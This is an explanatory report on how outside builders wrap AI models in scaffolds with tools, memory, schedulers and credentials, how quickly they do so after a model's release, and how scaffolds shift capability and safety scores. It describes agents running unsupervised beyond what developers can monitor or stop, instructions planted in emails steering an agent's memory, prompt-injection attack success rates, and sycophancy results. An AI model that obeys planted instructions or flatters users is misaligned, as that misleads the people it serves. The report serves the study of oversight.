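# Third-party scaffolds that give AI models abilities to act their developers never tested

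## What does a scaffold add to an AI model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can write an email but cannot send one, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. To get work done with it, programmers wrap it in a scaffold, which some call a harness or wrapper. A scaffold is ordinary software that collects the text the model needs, carries out the operations specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back in. A model in a scaffold is an agent when it takes several actions towards a goal without a person directing each one.

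The developer, the organisation that trained the model, tests it before release under conditions it chooses, often in its own scaffold. But anyone who can reach the model can write another scaffold, with different tools, a longer memory, looser permissions or access to a bank account. These outsiders are called builders, and the people or firms who then run the agents are called operators. Together they determine much of what a model can do in the world, and the developer may never have tried the combinations they choose.

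### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "move my dentist appointment to a morning next week" into an assistant connected to their calendar and email. This example follows the pattern in *How tool use works*, documentation for programmers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Other providers' interfaces work in much the same way.

The scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the builder's standing instructions, today's date, the user's sentence and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. This assistant's three tools are `find_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. The scaffold then sends the context to the model.

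The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments, here `find_events` with the search word "dentist". An accompanying label, called the stop reason, shows why the output ended, in this case because the model requested a tool. Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. In Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold's code reads the call, searches the calendar and finds one event, on Thursday at three, with the dental practice's email address in the notes.

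The scaffold then sends a second request containing everything in the first, plus the tool call and the search result, because the model kept none of it. This time the model returns a call to `send_email` with a short message asking the practice for a morning slot. The scaffold sends the email and reports success in a third request. The model then returns plain text telling the user that it has written to the practice, the stop reason changes to "end of turn", and the loop exits. The loop takes only a few lines of code, which run the tools and send back the results as long as the stop reason is a tool request. A refusal, or an output that hits its length limit, also ends the loop.

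By default, a run lasts as long as the model keeps requesting tools. A simple question takes a turn or two, while a complex programming task can chain dozens of tool calls. A builder can limit this. Anthropic's kit for embedding the loop behind Claude Code, its coding agent, can cap both the number of turns and spending. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the kit sets neither cap by default, but a budget is recommended for agents in production.

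The model also never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and whatever result the scaffold returns. In the first example in Anthropic's tutorial *Build a tool-using agent*, the model calls a tool to schedule a meeting with two colleagues. The program returns a fixed line of text saying it created the event, but it isn't connected to a calendar. If it were, the model's output could be exactly the same. Someone who tests a model by reading its output therefore learns what it requests, but the effects of those requests depend on code that somebody else may write later.

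### Memory, a scheduler and credentials

The dentist appointment, meanwhile, has not moved. The practice has yet to answer, and this agent will not be running when it does.

A scaffold can help a model continue work across sessions by giving it persistent memory. The simplest form is a file. At the end of a run, the scaffold saves a line such as "asked for a morning slot, awaiting reply" and puts it into the context next time. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of agent tools from the UK AI Security Institute, treats an agent's capacity for complex goals as partly dependent on how well its memory carries information from one context window (the text a model can take in at once) to the next. But if the agent saves a wrong date, or an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, that text can also steer runs that start days later.

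A scheduler starts the loop on a timer or when some event occurs, without a person there to look at the task first. With one, the dentist agent can run every hour, find the practice's offer of Tuesday at nine, accept it and update the calendar. This is already an ordinary commercial feature. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents, six of which can start on a trigger such as a new email or a database change and run with no human involvement. Much of this activity is routine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million tool calls, and automated "heartbeat checks" on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

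Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and payment details that let a scaffold act as the user on other services. Stein gives the example of a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool plus the user's Google login, or through a code-execution tool plus an access token. Only the first route required someone to build a tool for Drive. A general tool plus a credential can therefore replace a specific tool that nobody built. Given the login for the practice's booking site, for example, the dentist agent no longer needs to send email. Agents also stop when they lack a credential. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of the times the model itself stopped. An operator who supplies every credential in advance removes this reason to stop.

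### Capability, affordance and permission

These additions changed the model's affordances, the things a deployed system can do because of its surroundings, such as run commands, send email, remember information or make payments. They did not make the model better at writing or planning, which are capabilities, or skills of the model itself.

The distinction in this form comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, which the London evaluation organisation Apollo Research published in November 2023. The paper divides capabilities into three kinds. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining further affordances from its current position.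 The paper's example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It can find an online calculator, so adding the numbers is a reachable capability. New affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but do not change the absolute set. The reachable set is awkward to test because it isn't limited to what the system can do with its listed tools. For example, an agent with a browser and a stored payment card could obtain much of what is for sale online.

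Capabilities and affordances are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because scaffolds also contain prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that putting documentation for hacking software in the context may give a system offensive skills that the model lacked without it. They therefore treat the whole system, including prompts and reference databases, as what should be evaluated. Papers also differ in how they use the two terms. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework, uses "capabilities" for the actions an agent can carry out through its tools and "affordances" for the system's components and design, which is nearly the reverse.

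Permission to act is also separate from the affordance, the technical means of acting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has technical access to a social media site but is authorised only to read posts, not to publish them. It also describes the opposite case, a system that is authorised to publish posts but has no access to the site.

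An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, which its tools define. Its autonomy is the extent to which it runs without the user's involvement, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats as a design decision. An agent that can only call a calculator but works unattended all day has a tiny action space and high autonomy. One that has a browser and a command line but checks with its user before each step has a large action space and low autonomy. Feng and colleagues illustrate this independence by describing five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, ranging from one whose user directs every step to one whose user only watches. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of capability likewise informs the level of autonomy an organisation allows but does not determine it. The developer's training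 limits how well an agent uses its autonomy, but with a third-party scaffold, the builder or the operator decides how much autonomy it has.

### Who the outsiders are

Some people publish scaffolds as open-source frameworks that anyone can download. Sharkey and colleagues gave LangChain and AutoGPT as examples in 2023. The publisher need not run any agents or deal with the model's developer. Whoever downloads the code supplies an account with a model provider and becomes the operator. Open standards for connecting tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol, also let people who have written a single tool and no scaffold give models new abilities.

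Firms that build on an API, a programming interface billed by use, work with closed models that they can reach only through the provider's service. This is the usual commercial arrangement. Nearly all of the thirty agents in the index compiled by Staufer and colleagues run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine let the customer choose among providers. Responsibility is therefore split among the model provider, the firm that builds the agent and the customer. HubSpot, a business software company, sells agents that run on OpenAI's models and that its customers configure, so HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. The provider also sees only part of how an agent uses its model. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group separate requests to its API into sessions, so it studied outside agents one tool call at a time. It could not establish whether the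 financial trades in its sample were real.

Fine-tuners take open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and train them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlike framework authors and API customers, who leave the model as its developer made it, fine-tuners can change its skills and its tendency to refuse requests before putting it in a scaffold. They can do all of this on private hardware, with no provider handling the requests.

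### What "untested" can mean

Developers do test their models with tools, so a claim that an agent is untested needs some unpacking.

The simplest thing a scaffold can add is a tool that the model's developer never tested. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves functions that customers define. A developer can't test a booking tool that a customer will write next month. Good behaviour with a similar tool that it did test, such as email, probably often carries over. But Anthropic also trains Claude on its own published schemas for the command line, memory and the browser, and says that the model calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Results on familiar tools may therefore somewhat overstate how well the model handles custom ones.

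A scaffold can also give a model broader permissions for a familiar tool. A developer might test an email tool that saves drafts for approval, and an operator might let the same tool send emails directly. Users loosen permissions even inside a developer's own product: people new to Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is above 40%. Tight permissions change the steps a model takes as well as the result, because a model that receives a rejection typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Tests under tight permissions are therefore an imperfect guide to behavior under loose ones, and vice versa.

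The length of a run can be untested even when the tools and permissions are familiar. In Anthropic's study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for very long periods failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. Among other things, its models were worse at remembering instructions late in a long run. OpenAI concluded that a useful test should match the length of real runs.

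There is little public evidence that companies test whole agents. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the thirty products they indexed, and all four were sold by the company that had trained the model. The index covers what firms had made public by the end of 2025, so some may have tested privately.

An untested ability is not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Claude made these classifications from partial views of agents whose full design Anthropic could not see. The estimates are decent evidence about most use in early 2026, but weak evidence about the rare deployment that combines broad access with no supervision.

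### The premise of iterative safety

Much current safety practice relies on deploying AI in small steps, finding failures while they are small and fixing them before the next step. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why. The company once pictured artificial general intelligence arriving in a single sudden leap, for which it could only practise with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

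That argument assumes that each model differs only slightly from the last. It also assumes that developers test a model in conditions close to those in which people use it. Otherwise the lessons come from a system different from the one people use, and the first failure may not be minor. OpenAI accepts that the two sets of conditions will never match perfectly, so it begins with limited, monitored access and widens it gradually. It took this approach with the long-running model, pausing internal use, writing new tests based on the failures it had seen, adding monitoring of whole runs and then restoring limited access.

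Each part of that procedure relied on OpenAI controlling the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI chose who had access, and it could watch entire runs and stop them. When an outsider's agent uses a model through the provider's API, the provider can still close the account but may see only disconnected requests. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, the provider can't see the requests or cut off access.

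Developers also don't control how much a scaffold adds to a model's abilities. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. While that gap exists, a builder can make an agent much more capable without a new model by granting what others held back, and can add memory, a scheduler and credentials all at once. Sharkey and colleagues recommended in 2023 that any proposed change to a system's affordances, including new scaffolding, be audited first. They also noted that users could supply their own new scaffolding after release. A builder who does that has no obvious reason to propose the change to anyone.

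## How soon after a model's release do outsiders turn it into an agent?

How soon outsiders turn a new model into an agent depends on which event one counts. The connection lag ends when a builder first runs the new model in a scaffold. The affordance lag ends when somebody first gives models a new affordance, such as running code or editing a calendar. The adoption lag ends when large numbers of people use the result. In the best-documented cases, connection sometimes took hours, new affordances took weeks or months, and adoption took from three weeks to more than a year.

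### GPT-4 and the agents of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By 19 March, users were starting businesses with it in the "HustleGPT challenge", as Mollman reported in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (2023). They did this without a scaffold. GPT-4 proposed a business idea or drafted marketing copy, and the user did the rest of the work.

The Auto-GPT project existed two days after GPT-4's release. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, wrote it in an attempt to remove the need for a person, but published accounts disagree about when. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, wrote that Richards uploaded it on 30 March to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates a first version to 16 March. GitHub's record, which Ecosyste.ms republishes,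 resolves most of the disagreement. It dates the project's repository, its folder on GitHub, to 16 March at 09:21 UTC and lists Entrepreneur-GPT as one of its earlier names. The later date is that of the public demo, which is labelled 30/03/2023 in an early copy of the project's introduction, GitHub's *Auto-GPT*.

A creation date shows only that the folder existed, however, and the earliest surviving code did very little. GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, has a copy of one undated version, a program of about 250 lines. It sends GPT-4 a prompt with the goal of increasing its net worth and a list of twelve commands. The Google search command prints "Executing Google Search with term", followed by the search words, and returns that line to the model as the result without running a search. The commands for opening accounts and using websites don't do those things either. The prompt also offers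 a command named `memory_add`, but the code recognises only `commit_memory`, so a model that used it would get back "unknown command". The program also waits for a person to type something before every step.

Another undated version on GitLink includes a transcript in which the model does receive search results. They contain stray words from Google's page, such as "Feedback" and "About featured snippets", so somebody probably pasted them in by hand. The model, which had a starting balance of $100, used the results to settle on a blog about personal finance.

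The connection to GPT-4 may therefore have taken only days, but giving the model ways to act took longer. On 1 April, 18 days after GPT-4's release, Richards announced that Auto-GPT could write and run its own Python code, according to Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* (2026), an unsigned timeline that relies largely on archived pages and posts.

BabyAGI followed on 2 April. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had noticed the HustleGPT users and wanted to automate the whole process. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* puts the initial code at fewer than 150 lines. BabyAGI worked through a list of tasks, using a model to carry out each task, add new ones and reorder the list. But the original version did not act on its own answers, as Kahn noted, so a task such as contacting customers would only produce text. By 15 April, other programmers, including a team from the open-source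 toolkit LangChain, had published versions that acted on the internet. Richards and Nakajima could move so quickly mainly because they did not have to train a model and instead sent requests to existing ones in a loop.

The agents worked badly. Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each step by default, but it also had a continuous mode without approvals, which Latent Space considered "very likely to go wrong". Every pass through the loop was a paid request to OpenAI, so an agent that got stuck kept adding to the user's bill. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk. *AutoGPT (Original 2023)*, a course page from the engineering school VIPS, describes the original as "unreliable, expensive, and loopy", with hours spent making lists and searching Google. The project's own programmers acknowledged some of these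 problems after 275 pull requests (proposed code changes) in little over a week. In their release notes for version 0.3.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *Auto-GPT v0.3.0*, they attributed most of the remaining ones to the prompts and the memory system.

None of this slowed Auto-GPT's adoption. Kandi's *Entrepreneur-GPT Summary* lists 25 GitHub stars for the project under its first name; users give stars to bookmark projects they like. According to Brevis Research, the demo of 30 March drew about 40,000 views on Twitter, and the code-execution post two days later drew more than 4 million. One of the biggest boosts came from Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher then at OpenAI, the model's developer, who shared the second post and called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering. Auto-GPT reached the top of GitHub's worldwide trending list on 3 April, and by 14 April it had 49,200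 stars and 110 contributors. Stars measure curiosity better than use, because people can star a project without running it.

### Connecting a new model to a finished scaffold

In Auto-GPT's early code, a single line, `model="gpt-4"`, sets the model. To try a newer model from the same provider, a builder can often change only that name. Many scaffolds make this easier by turning the model into a setting. By mid-April 2023, Auto-GPT had about fifty settings, covering various model providers, databases and browsers. Because the model is easy to swap, a scaffold can support a new one on the day it is released.

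The connection lag can be close to zero because the scaffold already exists when the model comes out. A builder with early access can even connect a model before its public release.

In November 2025, the start-up Poetiq connected its scaffold to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release, having already done the groundwork on other models, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*. The scaffold solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model writes a program for each puzzle, and the scaffold runs the program, checks the output, has the model fix any errors and combines the results of several attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

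Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, then verified the scaffold on puzzles it keeps private. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own, at 81 cents a puzzle, and 54% in Poetiq's scaffold, at $31 a puzzle. Within weeks of the model's release, Poetiq had outscored Google's own mode for longer reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77 a puzzle.

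Poetiq's speed doesn't carry over to every kind of agent. ARC Prize noted that the scaffolds it had seen were specific to one domain and that the general method needs an automatic way to check answers. Business negotiations, unlike puzzles, usually don't provide one. Poetiq's scaffold also improved the model's results without giving it email, money or accounts, so the case is evidence only about the connection lag. Getting the best from a new model can also take further work. The Decoder reported that Poetiq had changed both its prompt and its code when it moved to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and reached 75% on the public puzzles, although the company said it had made no adjustments specific to that model.

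ARC Prize expected improvements of this kind to move "behind the API", into the developers' own systems. This seems to have partly happened. IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 83% on ARC-AGI-2, far above Poetiq's 54%. But by the time developers caught up with Poetiq, other outsiders had moved ahead again, with two newer scaffolds on the same list at 95% and 98%.

### The same feature from outsiders and from developers

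Access to Google Calendar gives a cleaner measure of the affordance lag, because an outsider and two developers all supplied it. In Stein's data, an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, within weeks of the release of the Model Context Protocol. The server let Claude and other assistants create and manage events. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August 2025. The unofficial server preceded Anthropic's tool by about four months and OpenAI's by about eight.

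This is a single example, which Stein chose as an illustration, and the outsiders' true lead may have been longer. In 2023, the notes for Auto-GPT's version 0.3.0 had already invited people to write plugins that would let it access a calendar or open a garage door. If anyone did, the lead over Anthropic was closer to two years. However, the unofficial server and the official tools were not equivalent. Users of the server had to find it, install it and trust a stranger's code with a Google account. The official tools were inside apps that millions of people already used, so their developers had more to lose from a mistake and more reason to wait.

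Some affordances also predate the model that makes them popular. Latent Space traces browser control to a 2021 demonstration in which GPT-3 used Chrome to buy AirPods. Web browsing for agents already existed when GPT-4 arrived, but it had lacked a model that could do it well enough to be worth the trouble. Developers can therefore learn something about how people will use their next model from what people already attempt, clumsily, with the current one.

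Writing new tools is probably getting quicker as well, because AI now does much of the programming. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and in 62% of those created in February 2026.

### From first appearance to wide use

The three weeks Auto-GPT took to reach the top of GitHub after its release are a poor guide to how long adoption takes. Stein counted about 80,000 downloads across all MCP servers in January 2025, two months after the protocol's release, and 14 million in February 2026. These figures measure installations, not use. A programmer who sets up the same server on ten virtual machines may be counted ten times, and a server run remotely may not be counted at all.

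Much of this growth went to established companies. Servers from registered firms such as PayPal, Stripe and Google contain under 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A hobbyist can be the first to give models a new ability, but wide use seems to depend a good deal on firms with reputations to protect. Anyone who wants to influence the pace therefore has more time, and fewer parties to deal with, than the date of the first unofficial tool would suggest.

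| Lag | Starting point | What happened | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | GPT-4 released, 14 March 2023 | Auto-GPT repository created, 16 March 2023 | 2 days, but no proof of working code |
| Connection | Gemini 3 released, 18 November 2025 | Poetiq runs it in an existing scaffold | Hours |
| Affordance | GPT-4 released, 14 March 2023 | Auto-GPT runs code that it has written, 1 April 2023 | 18 days |
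| Affordance | Unofficial Google Calendar server, 5 December 2024 | Anthropic ships its own calendar tool, April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Affordance | Unofficial Google Calendar server, 5 December 2024 | OpenAI ships its own calendar tool, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| Adoption | GPT-4 released, 14 March 2023 | Auto-GPT tops GitHub's trending list, 3 April 2023 | 20 days |
| Adoption | 80,000 monthly MCP server downloads, January 2025 | 14 million monthly downloads, February 2026 | 13 months |

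### Why the famous cases look faster than the rest

Nobody has measured how long after a model's release the typical builder gets an agent working, but it is surely longer than two days. People remember Auto-GPT and OpenClaw, the open-source agent that drew wide attention in 2026, because they spread quickly. Projects that took a year to work, or that nobody wanted, are rarely written about. Stein also excluded projects with no GitHub stars, along with duplicates, entries that were not really servers, and those with no clearly defined tools, which reduced 73,338 candidate MCP servers to 19,388.

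Counting from a model's release makes the famous cases look even faster. Auto-GPT was running its own code 18 days after GPT-4's release, but part of the groundwork was already in place. The prompting pattern known as ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and choosing a tool, dates from 2022.

These dates are also biased in the other direction, because they come from public repositories and announcements. A company that connected GPT-4 to its internal systems on 15 March 2023 would not appear in them. The first public example of an affordance therefore shows only that somebody had it by that date.

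The connection lag is the hardest of the three for safety testing. Operators of an established scaffold have already given it permissions and their credentials, and filled its memory. When they switch to a new model, the model gets all of this on its first day, so a developer that waits until release to test the combination will be testing it while the public uses it.

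## How much does a scaffold change what a model can do and how safely it behaves?

Moving a model from one scaffold to another can change its score on a set of tasks by less than one percentage point or by almost fifty. The effect on safety is harder to sum up because credible studies have measured different things and found different results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that two common scaffolds left models' average scores on safety benchmarks almost unchanged. But in *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), attacks on agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 6% of cases in one scaffold and 62% in another.

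### Expressing the gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain.

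Researchers calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement, such as a tool or a scaffold, by testing a model on a benchmark without it and then with it. They estimate how much training compute a developer would have needed to reach the second score by training alone, and divide that by the compute actually used to train the model. If a model in a scaffold does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

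Toolformer was a fairly small model that its builders fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Tool use therefore improved its results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. They were also cheap to develop, and any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many more organisations could therefore afford to improve a frontier model in 2023 than to train one.

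These estimates are rough, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. They took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and often could calculate only a lower bound. A gain of 20 on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

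Davidson and colleagues had especially little evidence on scaffolds, which they defined narrowly as programs that structure a model's reasoning or pass information between copies of it. Two of their three examples lacked the data for an estimate. The third, an agent called LATS, improved performance on a coding benchmark by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but it cost about 80 times as much to run as simple prompting. Their finding that most improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute rests mainly on tools, prompts, fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several answers.

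### The same models in different scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard now provides better data on scaffolds. It runs many models in more than one scaffold and records their accuracy and cost on agent tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and scientific programming. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used it to compare 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Most comparisons were between a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python code, and one designed for the benchmark.

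In the strongest cases, switching to the specialist scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a switch like this equaled roughly two years of that progress. A new scaffold can therefore suddenly let people do much more for the same money with models already released, even if the developer spaces out its releases.

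The gains differed by model. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing and reading files, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues contrast this variation with most advances in AI algorithms, which help nearly every model by a similar amount. They could not explain the variation, but suggest that some scaffolds may work better on small budgets and others on large ones.

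They claim that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. To test this, they first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which accounted for about half of the variation. Adding which scaffold was used then improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

This depends a good deal on the sample. All 18 models were frontier models, and including weak ones would probably have raised the share that models explained. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. The specialist scaffolds may also be fitted so closely to their benchmarks that they would do worse elsewhere. Nearly every result is relative to one general-purpose scaffold, and the specialists would have looked even better against a weaker one.

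*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 runs from the same leaderboard with a different statistical method. It could not tell whether models or scaffolds made more difference overall, with the probability about 50% either way. But it found an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds with the same average score can therefore let a model succeed at different tasks. If a developer finds that a model can't do something dangerous in one scaffold, a similar average score in another is only weak evidence that the model can't do it there either.

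A third analysis, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for differences between tasks. But most combinations of model and scaffold solved over 90% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. All three scaffolds also gave the model a command line, which a capable model can use to search and edit files without special tools. The scaffold had a larger effect on cost. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

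Other comparisons show much larger gaps in accuracy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialist coding scaffold and 34% in the general-purpose one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, and *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested models on long tasks in several languages.

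| Model | Benchmark | Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nearly 48 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 34 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder tasks | 28 (14 if runs hit by a software fault count as failures) | Starace |
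| GPT-5.5 | GAIA, harder tasks | 6 | Starace |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | 22.5 | *PolyWorkBench* |
| GLM-5.1 | PolyWorkBench | Under 1 | *PolyWorkBench* |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 7.5 | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |

There is some evidence that better models need less help from a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 34% to 54% depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73% to 78%, although it covers fewer scaffolds. Starace preregistered the prediction that better models would gain less, but on the harder GAIA tasks, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most. Part of that gain may have come from differences in tools, because the weakest scaffold had a web browser while the other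 two had web search and a text editor.

Developers may also have an advantage in building scaffolds for their own models. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, and speculated that Anthropic trains the model and the scaffold to work together. PolyWorkBench's results only partly fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in Claude Code than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but one of Alibaba's Qwen models also did best in Claude Code. Some of Claude Code's advantage is probably good design, which an outsider could copy.

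### ARC-AGI-3 and a proof in quantum computing

The largest recent score increases came with changes in memory and tools. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid-puzzle benchmark that made Poetiq known, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. A second scaffold used OpenAI's context features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. At the same reasoning setting, the score rose to 98.6% at about two-thirds of the cost. At a low reasoning setting, it rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

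So a model that looked mediocre at one setting solved nearly everything once it could reuse its earlier work. But the developer designed the features that made the difference, so the comparison doesn't measure what an outsider can add. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside scaffold that let it write and run code. Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and other small programs for the games, but ARC Prize published no score for those runs.

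Strands Agents, an outside builder that makes an open-source agent toolkit, ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 in a scaffold that builds on PRO-LONG. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% with the scaffold, against 30.16% without it. The scaffold logged every move and let the model search the log and write scripts, and the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. Strands Agents does not name the set of games, so the two scores may not be comparable. Even if they are, most of the difference could come from letting the model run code, which a builder can add in an afternoon, rather than from how the scaffold organises the work.

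The scaffold's contribution is even harder to isolate in the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The result implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof in November 2026, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The system ran on a non-public Anthropic model. An outside company can therefore get a major result from a model before the public has access to it, but most researchers can't test what that model would have done without the company's system.

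### Safety scores on text questions

Safety benchmarks usually question a model directly, without a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, revised October 2026) tested whether the scores still hold when the model runs inside one. It tested DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

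Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could then revise it. The third, map-reduce, split the question into sub-questions, sent each to the model in a separate call, and combined the replies in a final call.

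On average, the models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling results equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the figure by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

Much of this fall seems to come from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options when it split up a question. The calls that handled the parts had to reply without seeing them, and only the final call saw the full question. Gringras then put the options back for 200 of the bias and misconception questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none of it for Llama 4. Dropped options therefore explain only part of the fall, and the repair is an imperfect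 test because it also changed the wording of the prompts.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly but 32.2% in map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

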